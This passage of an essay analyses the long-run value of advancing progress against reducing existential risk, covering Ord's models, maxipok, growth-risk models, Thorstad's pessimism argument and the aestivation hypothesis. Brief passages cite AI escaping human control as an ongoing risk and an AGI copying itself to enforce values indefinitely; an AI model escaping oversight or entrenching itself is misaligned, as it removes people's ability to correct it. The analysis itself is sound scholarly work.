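
where v̄ is the average value per year. On a graph of v against time, V is the area under the curve.

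On the total view, v(t) is the total wellbeing of everyone alive at time t. The method also works with other theories of value, as long as they allow value to be added up across time. It would not work for someone who cares about the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. Ord does not discount later years.

He considers four simple ways to change the curve:

- An advancement brings every later stage of history forward by the same amount of time. Most of what Beckstead called speeding up belongs here.
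- A speed-up is a lasting increase in the rate of progress. With a 1% speed-up, people achieve in 100 years what would have taken them 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken them 1,010.
- A gain adds a fixed amount of value to every future year. Saving a species might do this, if the species has value in itself for as long as it exists.
- An enhancement makes every future year better by the same proportion, as a permanent improvement in people's values might.

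Suppose the next four years are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and every later year is worth 5. A ten-year future is then worth 40, and a thousand-year future is worth 4,990. The table compares what each change would add if the end date stayed the same. The advancement is one year, the gain is 0.1 a year, and the factor k is 1.01.

| Change | Value added | Ten-year future | Thousand-year future |
|---|---|---|---|
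| Advancement of a years | (v(T) − v(0)) × a | 4 | 4 |
| Speed-up by a factor k | (v(T) − v̄) × (1 − 1/k) × T | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gain of g per year | g × T | 1 | 100 |
| Enhancement by a factor k | (k − 1) × v̄ × T | 0.4 | 49.9 |
| Chance of survival multiplied by k | (k − 1) × v̄ × T | 0.4 | 49.9 |

The advancement adds 4 to either future. Moving the curve a year to the left removes the first year, worth 1, and adds another year at the end, worth 5. The years in between still happen, only sooner. A longer future has more of these years, but an advancement still swaps one early year for one late one, so its value depends on how good the late years are and not on how many there are.

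The safety measure multiplies the value of the whole future, so it is worth more the longer the future lasts. The advancement is worth ten times as much as the 1% rise in the chance of survival in the ten-year future, but less than a tenth as much in the thousand-year future.

Speed-ups do not always grow in value with the length of the future, although Ord lists them among the changes that do. If value levels off, as it does in the example, going faster along the flat part of the curve adds no value.

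### The million-year example

If the final years are about as good as the average year, and both are much better than today, an advancement beats a safety measure when

a/T > k − 1,

where k is the new chance of survival divided by the old one. Raising the chance from 80% to 81%, for instance, gives a k of 1.0125.

Ord applies this to a future of a million years, the lifespan of a typical species. Advancing progress by one year would then be worth about as much as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. If that chance starts at 80%, the break-even risk reduction is 0.00008 percentage points. That is 5,000 times the figure based on the shrinking universe, but Ord still considers it much easier to achieve than a year's advancement. He suggests that bringing all kinds of progress forward by a year might take about as much effort as everyone alive working for a year.

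This last point is weaker when the choice is about delay. It may take the whole world to advance everything by a year, but a few governments might be able to delay an important technology for that long. They would need to judge whether the delay would reduce risk by more than the break-even amount.

The comparison also changes if the last years are much better than the average. If settlers keep spreading in all directions, the break-even reduction rises fourfold, as it did in the billion-year calculation, to 0.00032 percentage points. If value instead grew by 1% a year until the end, a year's advancement would make every future year 1% better, and the break-even reduction would be about 0.8 percentage points. But such growth would multiply value by about 10⁴³ within 10,000 years, and Ord doubts that anything of intrinsic value can grow like that for so long.

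The main difficulty with enhancements is that somebody else might have made the same improvement later. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the people who started it first probably produced an advancement rather than a lasting speed-up. Similarly, a moral reform that later generations would have made anyway improves only the years before they would have made it. Preventing extinction easily avoids this difficulty, because nobody can reverse extinction later. This is a good reason to prefer safety even though the formulas for safety and enhancement are the same.

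### When progress brings the end closer

The table assumes that civilisation will end on a fixed date. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asked what happens if progress also changes that date. Progress does not affect when the Sun burns out, an asteroid strikes or a supervolcano erupts. It does affect when a war could be fought with new weapons, and it might affect when resources run out or when civilisation slowly declines into bureaucracy and decadence. If civilisation ends in one of these last three ways, advancing all progress by a year may also bring the end forward by a year.

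In the ten-year example, people would begin with the year worth 2 and stop after nine years. The total would be 39 instead of 40 because they would lose one year at today's level. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

Delay would have the opposite effect, adding a year at today's level. Suppose humanity lasts a million years and the average year is ten times as good as this one. A year's delay would then increase the value of the future by one part in ten million. The break-even risk reduction is therefore negative, meaning that delay would be worthwhile even if it raised the risk of catastrophe by up to 0.000008 percentage points.

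Ord says he is not arguing against progress, and he does not try to judge which kind of ending is more likely. He objects that people who study the value of progress hardly ever ask that question. Economists' models often have no end date, so there is always another good year to bring forward. This reminds him of a Ponzi scheme in which the debt never comes due.

The result is much less of a problem for space settlement than for progress on Earth. Let P be the probability that the end date is fixed. Advancing progress by a year has an expected value of about P × v(T) − v(0), which is positive when P is greater than v(0)/v(T). If the final years are ten times as good as the present, P has to be above 10%. But on Bostrom's biological count, a settled supercluster would hold more than ten trillion times as many people as the Earth does now. On the total view, even a one-in-a-trillion chance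 of a fixed end date would then make the advancement good in itself.

The possibility of self-destruction reduces the loss from delay. Ord treats Bostrom's 2003 case as a temporary advancement, in which settlers start earlier but the stars still burn out at the same time. If civilisation destroys itself long before it runs short of stars, it loses almost nothing by starting a year late. If there is an even chance of this, and the two kinds of future are equally valuable, the break-even risk reduction halves, from 0.000000016 to 0.000000008 percentage points.

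An advancement might also let humanity skip some danger. Beckstead puts the chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth at about one in a million per century, or one in 100 million per year. Even if every such impact wiped out humanity, escaping a year of this risk would make up for only a tenth of what the advancement loses in the million-year example. In a billion-year future, it would make up for the loss a hundred times over. Ord is cautious about relying on this, because natural risks are small and progress seems to be creating larger ones.

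When the essay appeared, one reader suggested that suffering on factory farms may already outweigh everything good about human lives, in which case skipping a year at today's level would be an improvement. Ord agreed that this follows from his model, though few advocates of progress would want to defend progress that way.

Others doubted that a society can stand still, and argued that without progress it would decline and become more vulnerable. This is a reason to prevent stagnation, but it does not show that going faster than the expected pace is better.

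Another reader pointed out that nobody can advance everything at once, so every real policy favours some kinds of progress over others. Forethought's essay does consider this, and Ord concludes that if advancing everything would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be even worse than advancing everything. Moral and institutional progress might deserve encouragement, while science, technology and economic growth might need to slow down.

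### Maxipok and the world government

In 2002, Bostrom proposed maxipok, a rule of thumb that someone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In 2013, he defended it by pointing to the enormous expected value that such a catastrophe would destroy. Maxipok treats all OK outcomes as equally good, so it gives no weight to enhancements.

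MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, argued that this could lead people to do harm. They set out the mathematics in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. An action x changes the expected value, compared with a baseline b, by

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

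The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future will be if there is no catastrophe.

In their main example, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would make authoritarian control permanent and lower the value of all future civilisation by 5%. If a good future is worth 100, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5. Following maxipok would mean forming the world government, even though the expected value would fall from 99 to 95, a loss of about 4%.

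The numbers are invented. If the risk of extinction without a world government were above 5%, forming one would be right instead. Still, a safety measure that removes a 1% risk is not worth having if it makes the surviving future more than 1% worse.

The same reasoning applies to a year's delay. If the delay loses one part in 5 billion of the future's value, better decisions made during that year have to improve the future by only the same fraction to make up for the loss, even if the risk of catastrophe does not change. But if whoever enforces the delay makes the future permanently 0.1% worse, the break-even risk reduction rises to about 0.08 percentage points, five million times the usual figure. The way people delay could therefore matter far more than the length of the delay.

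### Are good futures nearly all alike?

Maxipok would be close to correct if futures divided sharply into very good and very bad ones, as Bostrom suggested in his reply to Beckstead. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three reasons to accept it. One is that the value of an outcome may have a ceiling that most surviving civilisations would approach.

Another is that any reasonably good civilisation may eventually develop the best kind of society. Rich people run out of things to buy for themselves, so they might end up using most of their resources to do good even if they only weakly want to. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing arguments that might change his mind. People who sincerely want to do good might also be wrong about what is good, and use their galaxies to build temples to a god.

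The last reason is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any other likely use, which would make every future that missed it almost worthless by comparison. In one survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But few people would trade a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible. Neither observation is much evidence about how civilisations might use whole galaxies, and MacAskill and Assadi reasonably leave the question open.

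Their stronger argument against Dichotomy works even if the best uses of space are far better than the rest. Different groups may divide up space, and only some of them may put their share to the best use. The value of the future could then lie anywhere between almost nothing and almost the maximum, depending on how much each group controls. A small change in the shares would make the future slightly better or worse without causing or preventing an existential catastrophe.

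### Whether anything else lasts

One could still defend Bostrom's rule by arguing that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects, since empires and ideologies have always faded. In the world government example, the harm has to last through about a fifth of the future's value to outweigh removing a 1% risk. If authoritarian control lasted a million years of a billion-year future, forming the government would be the right choice.

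Forethought's paper gives two reasons why this century's choices could last far longer than earlier ones. First, the initial division of star systems may be permanent because star systems are easy to defend. Second, artificial general intelligence could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because a digital enforcer can make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places and check its current goals against the originals. A dictator who held power for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then build such an enforcer. MacAskill and Assadi think an arrangement like this is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to die out.

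That estimate is a judgement, not the result of a model. In the comments on *Against Maxipok*, one reader doubted that even an AI with fixed values would stay the same, because it would keep learning about the world and might come to understand the words that define its goals differently. It might also make some choices at random, and over a very long time chance could end its rule. These doubts deserve some weight, but persistence can matter even if they are partly right. If the authoritarian control has a one-in-five chance of lasting, the two sides of the world-government example are about equal.

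MacAskill and Assadi would replace maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", which they define as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the rights of digital beings and the rules for dividing up space.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

The best defence of maxipok is that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which can give the wrong answer in an invented case and still be more useful than the alternatives. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* pointed out that showing that better actions exist does not give people a reliable way to find them. The commenter also questioned whether maxipok needs anything as strong as Dichotomy. Perhaps most arrangements that could become permanent and lead away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the value. These would already count as existential catastrophes,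 and a world government that loses only 5% of the value would be an unusual case.

Maxipok is also easier to agree on. Another commenter argued that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last. Almost nobody is working for extinction, whereas a person trying to improve the future's values may be working against someone with the opposite idea of what would improve them.

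A third commenter argued that dividing space among very many groups could support maxipok. The good and bad groups would average out, so most surviving futures would have about the same total value and nobody could do much to change it. But with a thousand equal groups, turning one from worthless to excellent would still add as much as a thousandth of the maximum value, roughly what MacAskill and Assadi require of a grand challenge.

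Maxipok therefore seems a good guide to choices such as tracking asteroids, which reduce risk without deciding who will govern or what they will value, but it is a poor guide when the safety measure itself gives someone lasting power. A worldwide delay in settling space could be either kind. If every country simply waited, maxipok would probably give the right answer. If one government had to become strong enough to make all the others wait, anyone deciding whether to support the delay would also need to estimate what that government would do with its power afterwards.

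## 2014 to 2026: Whether faster technology lowers or raises total risk

Beckstead suspected that the speed of technological progress matters mostly through its effect on the risk of catastrophe, but he could not say whether faster progress makes humanity safer. The answer depends largely on whether danger builds up over time or comes with each new technology.

### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. The chance of an asteroid impact is about twice as high over two centuries as over one, and the cumulative chance of nuclear war grows while rival countries have nuclear weapons. A step risk comes only once, during a transition such as the arrival of superintelligence. Preparation can reduce a step risk, but going faster does not reliably do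 so, just as running through a minefield does not make it safer.

Suppose that the present state of the world carries a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year. A new technology would end that danger, but there is a 5% chance that its arrival causes a catastrophe. If it arrives now, the chance of survival is 95%. If it arrives a year later, after preparations have reduced the step risk to s, the chance of survival is

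0.999 × (1 − s).

This is above 95% only if s is below about 4.905%, so a year's delay helps only if it cuts the step risk by about 0.1 percentage points or more. The shrinking affectable universe adds 0.00000002 points to this requirement, so the state risk matters about five million times as much as the lost galaxies.

How long to wait depends on how quickly preparation reduces the step risk. If preparation halves that risk every ten years, it is best to wait about 18 years, by which time the overall chance of survival has risen to 96.8%. If halving it takes a century, the first year of waiting cuts the step risk by only 0.03 percentage points, and it is better to go ahead at once.

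Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to AI. A model already in use might escape human control in any given month, which is a state risk, while training a stronger model with unknown properties is a step risk. Slower progress spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged unless developers use the time for safety research. In one scenario, a delay of up to a year reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. The scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

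### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom also recommended differential technological development: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Suppose that terrorists will be able to engineer a deadly virus in 14 years, that a reliable defence will take 24 years, and that each year in between carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The total risk over the ten-year gap is about 1%. Bringing both technologies forward by five years changes neither the gap nor the risk. Doubling the pace of all research shortens the gap to five years and halves the risk. Developing the defence first removes the risk and need not delay space settlement.

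The economist Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 remark that it is never possible to separate "the lions from the lambs", meaning harmful technology from useful technology. Von Neumann thought that even military secrecy works for only about half a decade. Clancy replies that a few years could be quite valuable now, if AI is about to transform society.

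### Why richer societies might buy more safety

If technology keeps making the world more dangerous, hurrying seems foolish. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft he revised the following year, gave a reason to expect the danger to peak and then decline. In his model, the yearly risk of catastrophe is

δ = k × C^ε / H^β,

where C is total consumption, H is total spending on safety, and k is a constant. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and how strongly safety spending lowers it. Aschenbrenner's main simulation uses 0.4 for ε and 0.3 for β. If consumption and safety spending both double, the yearly risk rises by about 7%, so a society that always spends the same share of its income on safety becomes steadily less safe.

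But richer people are likely to spend a larger share on safety, because a second car adds less to someone's life than the first, while staying alive remains just as important. Economists use γ to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and many estimates put it above 1. If γ is 1.5, giving up 1% of income reduces wellbeing by 29% less once income has doubled. People then move workers and scientists into safety work, until the yearly risk stops rising and falls towards zero. Aschenbrenner calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists have proposed for pollution.

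He then simulated 30 years of faster growth by raising population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The yearly risk was higher at first, and even observers hundreds of years later would have concluded that growth had made the world more dangerous. But people became rich enough to care about safety sooner, and the chance of long-run survival rose from 19.3% to 20.8%.

Faster growth lowers total risk in Aschenbrenner's model only if it leaves people permanently richer. When he simulated 40 years of faster population growth followed by 40 years of none, the chance of survival fell by 0.17 percentage points. If consumption raises risk much more strongly than safety spending lowers it, and new ideas become harder to find, catastrophe is certain however fast the economy grows. He thought the sparse evidence made this case "surprisingly possible".

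### Moving faster through the same dangers

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, began with a simpler argument. Suppose the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology A. If technology advances at a rate A′, the time spent at each level is proportional to 1/A′. Adding up the risk over all future time gives

X = ∫ δ(A) / A′ dA,

and the probability of survival is e^(−X). Going through every level twice as fast halves X. This holds even when the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one, because humanity would have to go through them anyway. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary change of speed makes no difference.

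They also gave a numerical example in which society chooses how much to spend on safety. Risk is now 0.1% a year and peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival is 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same reasoning, holding all technology still for a year lowers it by about 0.065 points, so on their figures a one-year pause would have to reduce risk by that much to break even. That is again about five million times the loss from the shrinking universe.

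Step risks make the result less clear. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that the yearly risk grows with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Suppose humanity develops the same technologies twice as fast:

- If ζ is 1, the yearly risk doubles but lasts half as long, so the total stays the same.
- If ζ is 2, the yearly risk quadruples and the total doubles.
- If ζ is 0.5, the yearly risk rises by 41% and the total falls by 29%.

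Safety spending makes it more likely that faster technology lowers total risk, particularly when one measure protects against several dangers at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses, for example, covers every laboratory in a city, however many experiments they run. Protective equipment lacks this advantage, since every laboratory needs its own, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their model exaggerates it.

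Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". The rate depends on how large the risk from new technology is relative to the state risk. Suppose the state risk is 0.1% a year and the risk from new technology rises with the square of the growth rate. If growth of 2% a year creates a technology risk of 0.025% a year, the total risk of reaching a given level of technology is lowest at 4% growth, so a world growing at 2% should speed up. If growth of 2% instead creates a technology risk of 0.4% a year, the safest rate is 1%, and that world should slow down.

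2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's account of the revised paper, goes further and says that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions". But the second case requires only a technology risk a few times larger than the state risk. The paper's warning about stagnation also concerns a world that stops advancing permanently, not one that pauses for a year.

### When speed makes things worse

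The argument for speed assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. Humanity then has a chance of surviving for good if technology grows slowly enough, but with faster growth the danger increases more quickly than safety measures improve, and catastrophe becomes certain. Treaties might follow a timetable like this, because faster technological progress does not make diplomats negotiate faster.

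The wealth effect also requires governments to spend sensibly on safety, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting failure to do so could reverse their result. Preventing extinction benefits everyone, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one commenter argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. This is probably the strongest objection, because getting richer does not reduce a country's fear of its rivals.

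Safety spending could also come too late. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that people might lock in the values of a powerful AI before they realise that their growing consumption is adding to the risk. By then they would have the money to fix the problem but would no longer be able to.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a higher risk of extinction can discourage people from investing in safety just when it is most needed. The risk makes people more impatient, since the future they would be investing in is less likely to happen. The paper recommends binding international agreements to counteract this.

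Nobody has tested these models against history, and there is no obvious way to do so because the fall in risk they predict may be centuries away. A review on the EA Forum, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, found some strong objections to Aschenbrenner's first model and advised readers not to let it change their views much. The models are more useful for identifying which factors determine whether faster technology raises total risk than for predicting whether it will.

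### Clancy and the dangers of biology

In his report, first published in 2023, Clancy examined whether philanthropists should try to speed up science, given that biologists may soon make it much easier to engineer deadly viruses. He focused on biology partly because universities still do most of the fundamental research there, whereas companies drive progress in AI.

Ignoring such dangers, he estimated that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If civilisation were sure to survive, science would be worth accelerating unless the new dangers killed more than about 0.15% of the world's population each year, which is now roughly 12 million people.

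Clancy took estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament in which 170 people debated long-run risks. About half were subject experts, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The typical expert gave about a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, while the typical superforecaster gave a 4% chance. Clancy inferred that both groups expected yearly deaths well below the 0.15% threshold.

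The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about extinction, with the experts' forecasts implying a yearly risk 140 times as high. In one version of the model, the experts' figure makes faster science harmful if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present-day wellbeing. By simple proportion, the superforecasters' figure would raise that threshold to roughly 14,000 years.

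Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk. But for someone who accepts Bostrom's picture of the future, even that risk far outweighs the benefits to health and income, because a billion years of settled galaxies is worth far more than either threshold. The case for faster science then depends on whether it changes the total risk.

Clancy describes how faster technology could raise total risk. Suppose AI companies will develop a defence against engineered viruses, and work in university laboratories does not affect when they finish. Faster biology would then bring the danger sooner but not the defence, adding a year of risk for every year gained. Delaying biology by a year would reduce the total risk without any extra precautions. But if biologists have to develop the defence, faster research could shorten the dangerous period. Clancy found some evidence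 for this in recent scientific history and in the tournament forecasts.

### Thorstad's challenge

So far, the assumption has been that surviving the present dangers could lead to a very long future. The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asked what happens if the dangers never end. He extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

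V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Suppose people could remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. Each term would lose one factor of (1 − r), and the expected value would become

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.

The gain is v/r − v(1 − r)/r, which equals v whatever r is. With a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth 4v before the improvement and 5v after it. With a risk of 1%, it is worth 99v before and 100v after. When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove but less of a future to save, and the two effects cancel.

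Making this century perfectly safe is therefore worth one more century like this one, which is a great deal but not astronomical. Thorstad concludes that believing the risk is very high weakens the case for giving safety overwhelming priority. *The Paradox of Doom* relies on much the same effect but treats it as a failing that institutions should correct.

Bostrom's trade-off between safety and delay also changes. If settlement and everything after it happens a year late, humanity has to survive one more year to reach each stage. At a risk of 20% a century, or about 0.22% a year, the delay loses about 0.22% of the future's expected value. To break even, a year's delay has to reduce this century's risk by about 0.18 percentage points, some 11 million times the figure based on the shrinking of the reachable universe. Reducing this century's risk from 20% to 19% justifies a delay of between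 five and six years, instead of ten million, and eliminating it entirely justifies a delay of only a century.

Value might grow as settlers spread through space. If every century has the same value, v, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad calculates that the same cut is worth 60.5v if the value of each century grows with the cube of time. Growth therefore makes safety far more valuable relative to present-day causes. It does not change how much delay a given cut in risk is worth, because a year's delay still exposes the whole of that more valuable future to one more year of risk.

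### If the danger passes

The usual reply is that humanity is in a temporary dangerous period, which Carl Sagan called the "time of perils". If the risk later falls to a very low level, surviving this century makes a long future possible. Thorstad accepts this reasoning but shows that it depends on strong assumptions. The table gives his figures for the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, in multiples of v.

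| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The dangerous period has to be short because few civilisations would survive a long one. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend has good reason to concentrate on surviving until Monday. If the danger lasted all year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did on the first day.

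The later risk also has to be extremely low, about one in ten million per century for an expected future of a billion years. But even a 1% chance that it falls this far gives an expected future of about ten million years. Raising the chance of surviving the present dangers from 80% to 81% would then justify a delay of some 125,000 years. Under Thorstad's model, such a gain in safety justifies only a short delay for someone who is almost certain that the risk will stay high, but not for anyone less certain.

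Thorstad doubts the main reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how this would reduce the risk by a factor of thousands. Uniting the world would help countries consider everyone's safety instead of only their own. But India and China each already have more than 15% of the world's population, so considering everyone would make safety less than seven times as important to them. For the United States, with about 4%, safety would become about 25 times as important.

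Thorstad also questions Aschenbrenner's first model, in which consumption causes the risk, because most of the feared dangers come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also send one towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner made technology the source of risk in their 2024 model and think it withstands the criticism, but their conclusion still depends on governments responding well. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that a powerful AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

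Space settlement is the remaining way technology might lower total risk. Colonies would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a hostile superintelligence that could take over the Earth but not a few settlements on Mars. Settlements around other stars might be far enough apart to offer real protection, but only after many millennia.

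If he is right about this, delaying settlement does less harm than his model suggests. Holding back all technology for a year could prolong the dangerous period and add 0.22% of risk. Postponing only settlement would not prolong that period, because settlement would not have ended it. If the danger lasts one century and the later risk is 0.01% a century, the expected future is about a million years. The break-even risk reduction for postponing only settlement is then about 0.00008 percentage points instead of 0.18.

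## 2017 to 2019: Whether it pays to wait before using resources

In 2017 three researchers argued that a civilisation that had settled other stars should save nearly all of their energy for hundreds of billions of years or more, because it could do far more computing with the same energy once the universe was colder. If so, delaying settlement might waste much less than Bostrom's count of lives lost per second suggests.

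### The cost of erasing a bit

The argument rests on the Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, at random, and a computer resets it to 0. Two possible states have become one, so the memory is more orderly. Total disorder, or entropy, cannot fall, so at least as much disorder must appear somewhere else. It usually leaves as heat, and the minimum heat is kT ln 2, as in Ćirković's earlier estimate, where T is the temperature of whatever receives the heat. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, derives the limit in two steps. Erasing a bit creates a fixed amount of entropy, and getting rid of that entropy takes energy. The later dispute depends on the difference between these two steps. According to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021), experimenters confirmed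 the limit in 2012 and demonstrated a quantum version in 2018.

| Where the heat goes | Degrees above absolute zero | Least energy per erased bit (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| A room | 300 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| The sky today | 2.7 | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ |
| The coldest the sky will get | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ |

The sky's temperature is that of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which cools as space expands. It can't fall below a certain minimum, because accelerating expansion produces a faint radiation of its own that never cools. Even reversible computers make errors, and correcting them requires erasing bits.

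### Endless life on a finite supply of energy

The idea of making energy last by living in the cold goes back to Dyson's *Time without end* (1979). Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material, and that a copy of a creature at half the temperature would live the same life at half the speed. Each moment of experience would then need half the energy and take twice as long, so the creature would use a quarter of the power.

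The obstacle is waste heat, because the most heat that a given amount of matter can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature. At half the temperature, the creature produces a quarter as much heat, but the most it can radiate falls to an eighth. If it kept cooling down, it would eventually produce heat faster than it could radiate it. Dyson's solution was for life to hibernate between bursts of activity and radiate heat all the time.

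In Dyson's example, both the temperature and the share of time spent awake fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. Total experience then grows as t^(1/4), without limit, but it doubles only when the universe is 16 times as old. Power use falls as t^(−9/8), fast enough that the total energy used over all time is finite. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live for ever on about as much energy as the Sun gives out in eight hours.

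Dyson assumed that the universe would keep cooling forever. After astronomers discovered that its expansion is accelerating, Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, pointed out that the sky's temperature would never fall below a certain minimum. Staying colder than that takes a refrigerator, which uses energy. Every moment of experience therefore requires some minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of moments. Hibernation also needs an alarm clock, which uses power and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it.

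Krauss and Starkman thought that eternal life was implausible in any expanding universe, because no civilisation could collect an infinite amount of energy. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson's scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, but Dyson defended its core by replacing digital computers with analog ones. Krauss and Starkman estimated that the end would be more than 10⁵⁰ years away. The temperature floor rules out an infinite future, but it is about 10³⁰ times colder than the sky today.

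### Sleeping through the warm era

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed that an advanced civilisation might secure its resources early, lie dormant while the universe cools, and then start computing, when each joule can erase more bits. They compared this to aestivation, in which animals sleep through a hot summer. Members of the civilisation who slept through the wait would not notice it. The temperature halves each time space doubles in scale, and by their figures it reaches its minimum after about a hundred halvings, or 1.4 trillion years. One joule would then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does now. Converting the Earth's mass to energy at that point would power more computing than converting the whole observable universe today.

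The full multiplier is hardly usable, because at the sky's minimum temperature a computer the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Sandberg and his colleagues consider a working temperature of a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero more realistic. The sky will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years, when the multiplier will be about 270 million.

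A civilisation that waits to use its resources might be destroyed before it can use them. If waiting 1.4 trillion years multiplies the value of the future by 10³⁰, the wait is worthwhile in expectation only if the chance of surviving it is above 10⁻³⁰. This requires a constant risk of less than about one in 20 billion a year, some 20,000 times lower than Ord's estimate of the natural risks to humanity. A civilisation spread over many galaxies might manage this by keeping spare copies of everything important.

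Sandberg and his colleagues offered aestivation as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens if space is easy to settle. They suggested that the aliens may be asleep. For this explanation to hold, some civilisations must have matured long before ours, spread over large regions, settled their internal conflicts and learned to keep rivals out. At least some of them must also have chosen to sleep, and their sleep must be almost invisible.

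The last requirement is the hardest to believe. A sleeping civilisation could let the stars burn, because they turn little of their mass into light. But it would lose the gas and stars that colliding galaxies throw out, and the galaxies that the expansion of space carries away. On optimistic assumptions, a civilisation that gathered distant matter could collect about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster. This work would be easy to see, and astronomers have seen nothing like it.

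Sandberg and his colleagues concluded that any sleepers nearby must have little interest in extra matter from outside their own region or in keeping their scattered parts in contact. They suggested looking for galaxies that lose suspiciously little matter and clusters heavier than the standard cosmology predicts. According to a post announcing the paper, *Hidden universal expansion*, even sleepers should have machines collecting gas and stopping stars from drifting away.

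In a forum discussion of *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, one commenter asked why nobody would collect today's starlight, since doing so would not reduce the computing anyone could do later. Others objected that a single impatient civilisation would undermine the explanation. These are good reasons to doubt that the universe is full of dormant alien civilisations, but waiting could still be worthwhile if there are no aliens.

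### Somewhere else to put the disorder

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel disputed the hypothesis's physics. Bennett is a pioneer of the physics of computation, Hanson is the economist who modelled the race for the stars, and Riedel is a physicist. They argued that computers use up order rather than energy. They called this order negentropy, the amount of extra disorder a system could absorb before reaching its maximum. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory at any temperature, so a given supply erases as much memory today as it would in a trillion years.

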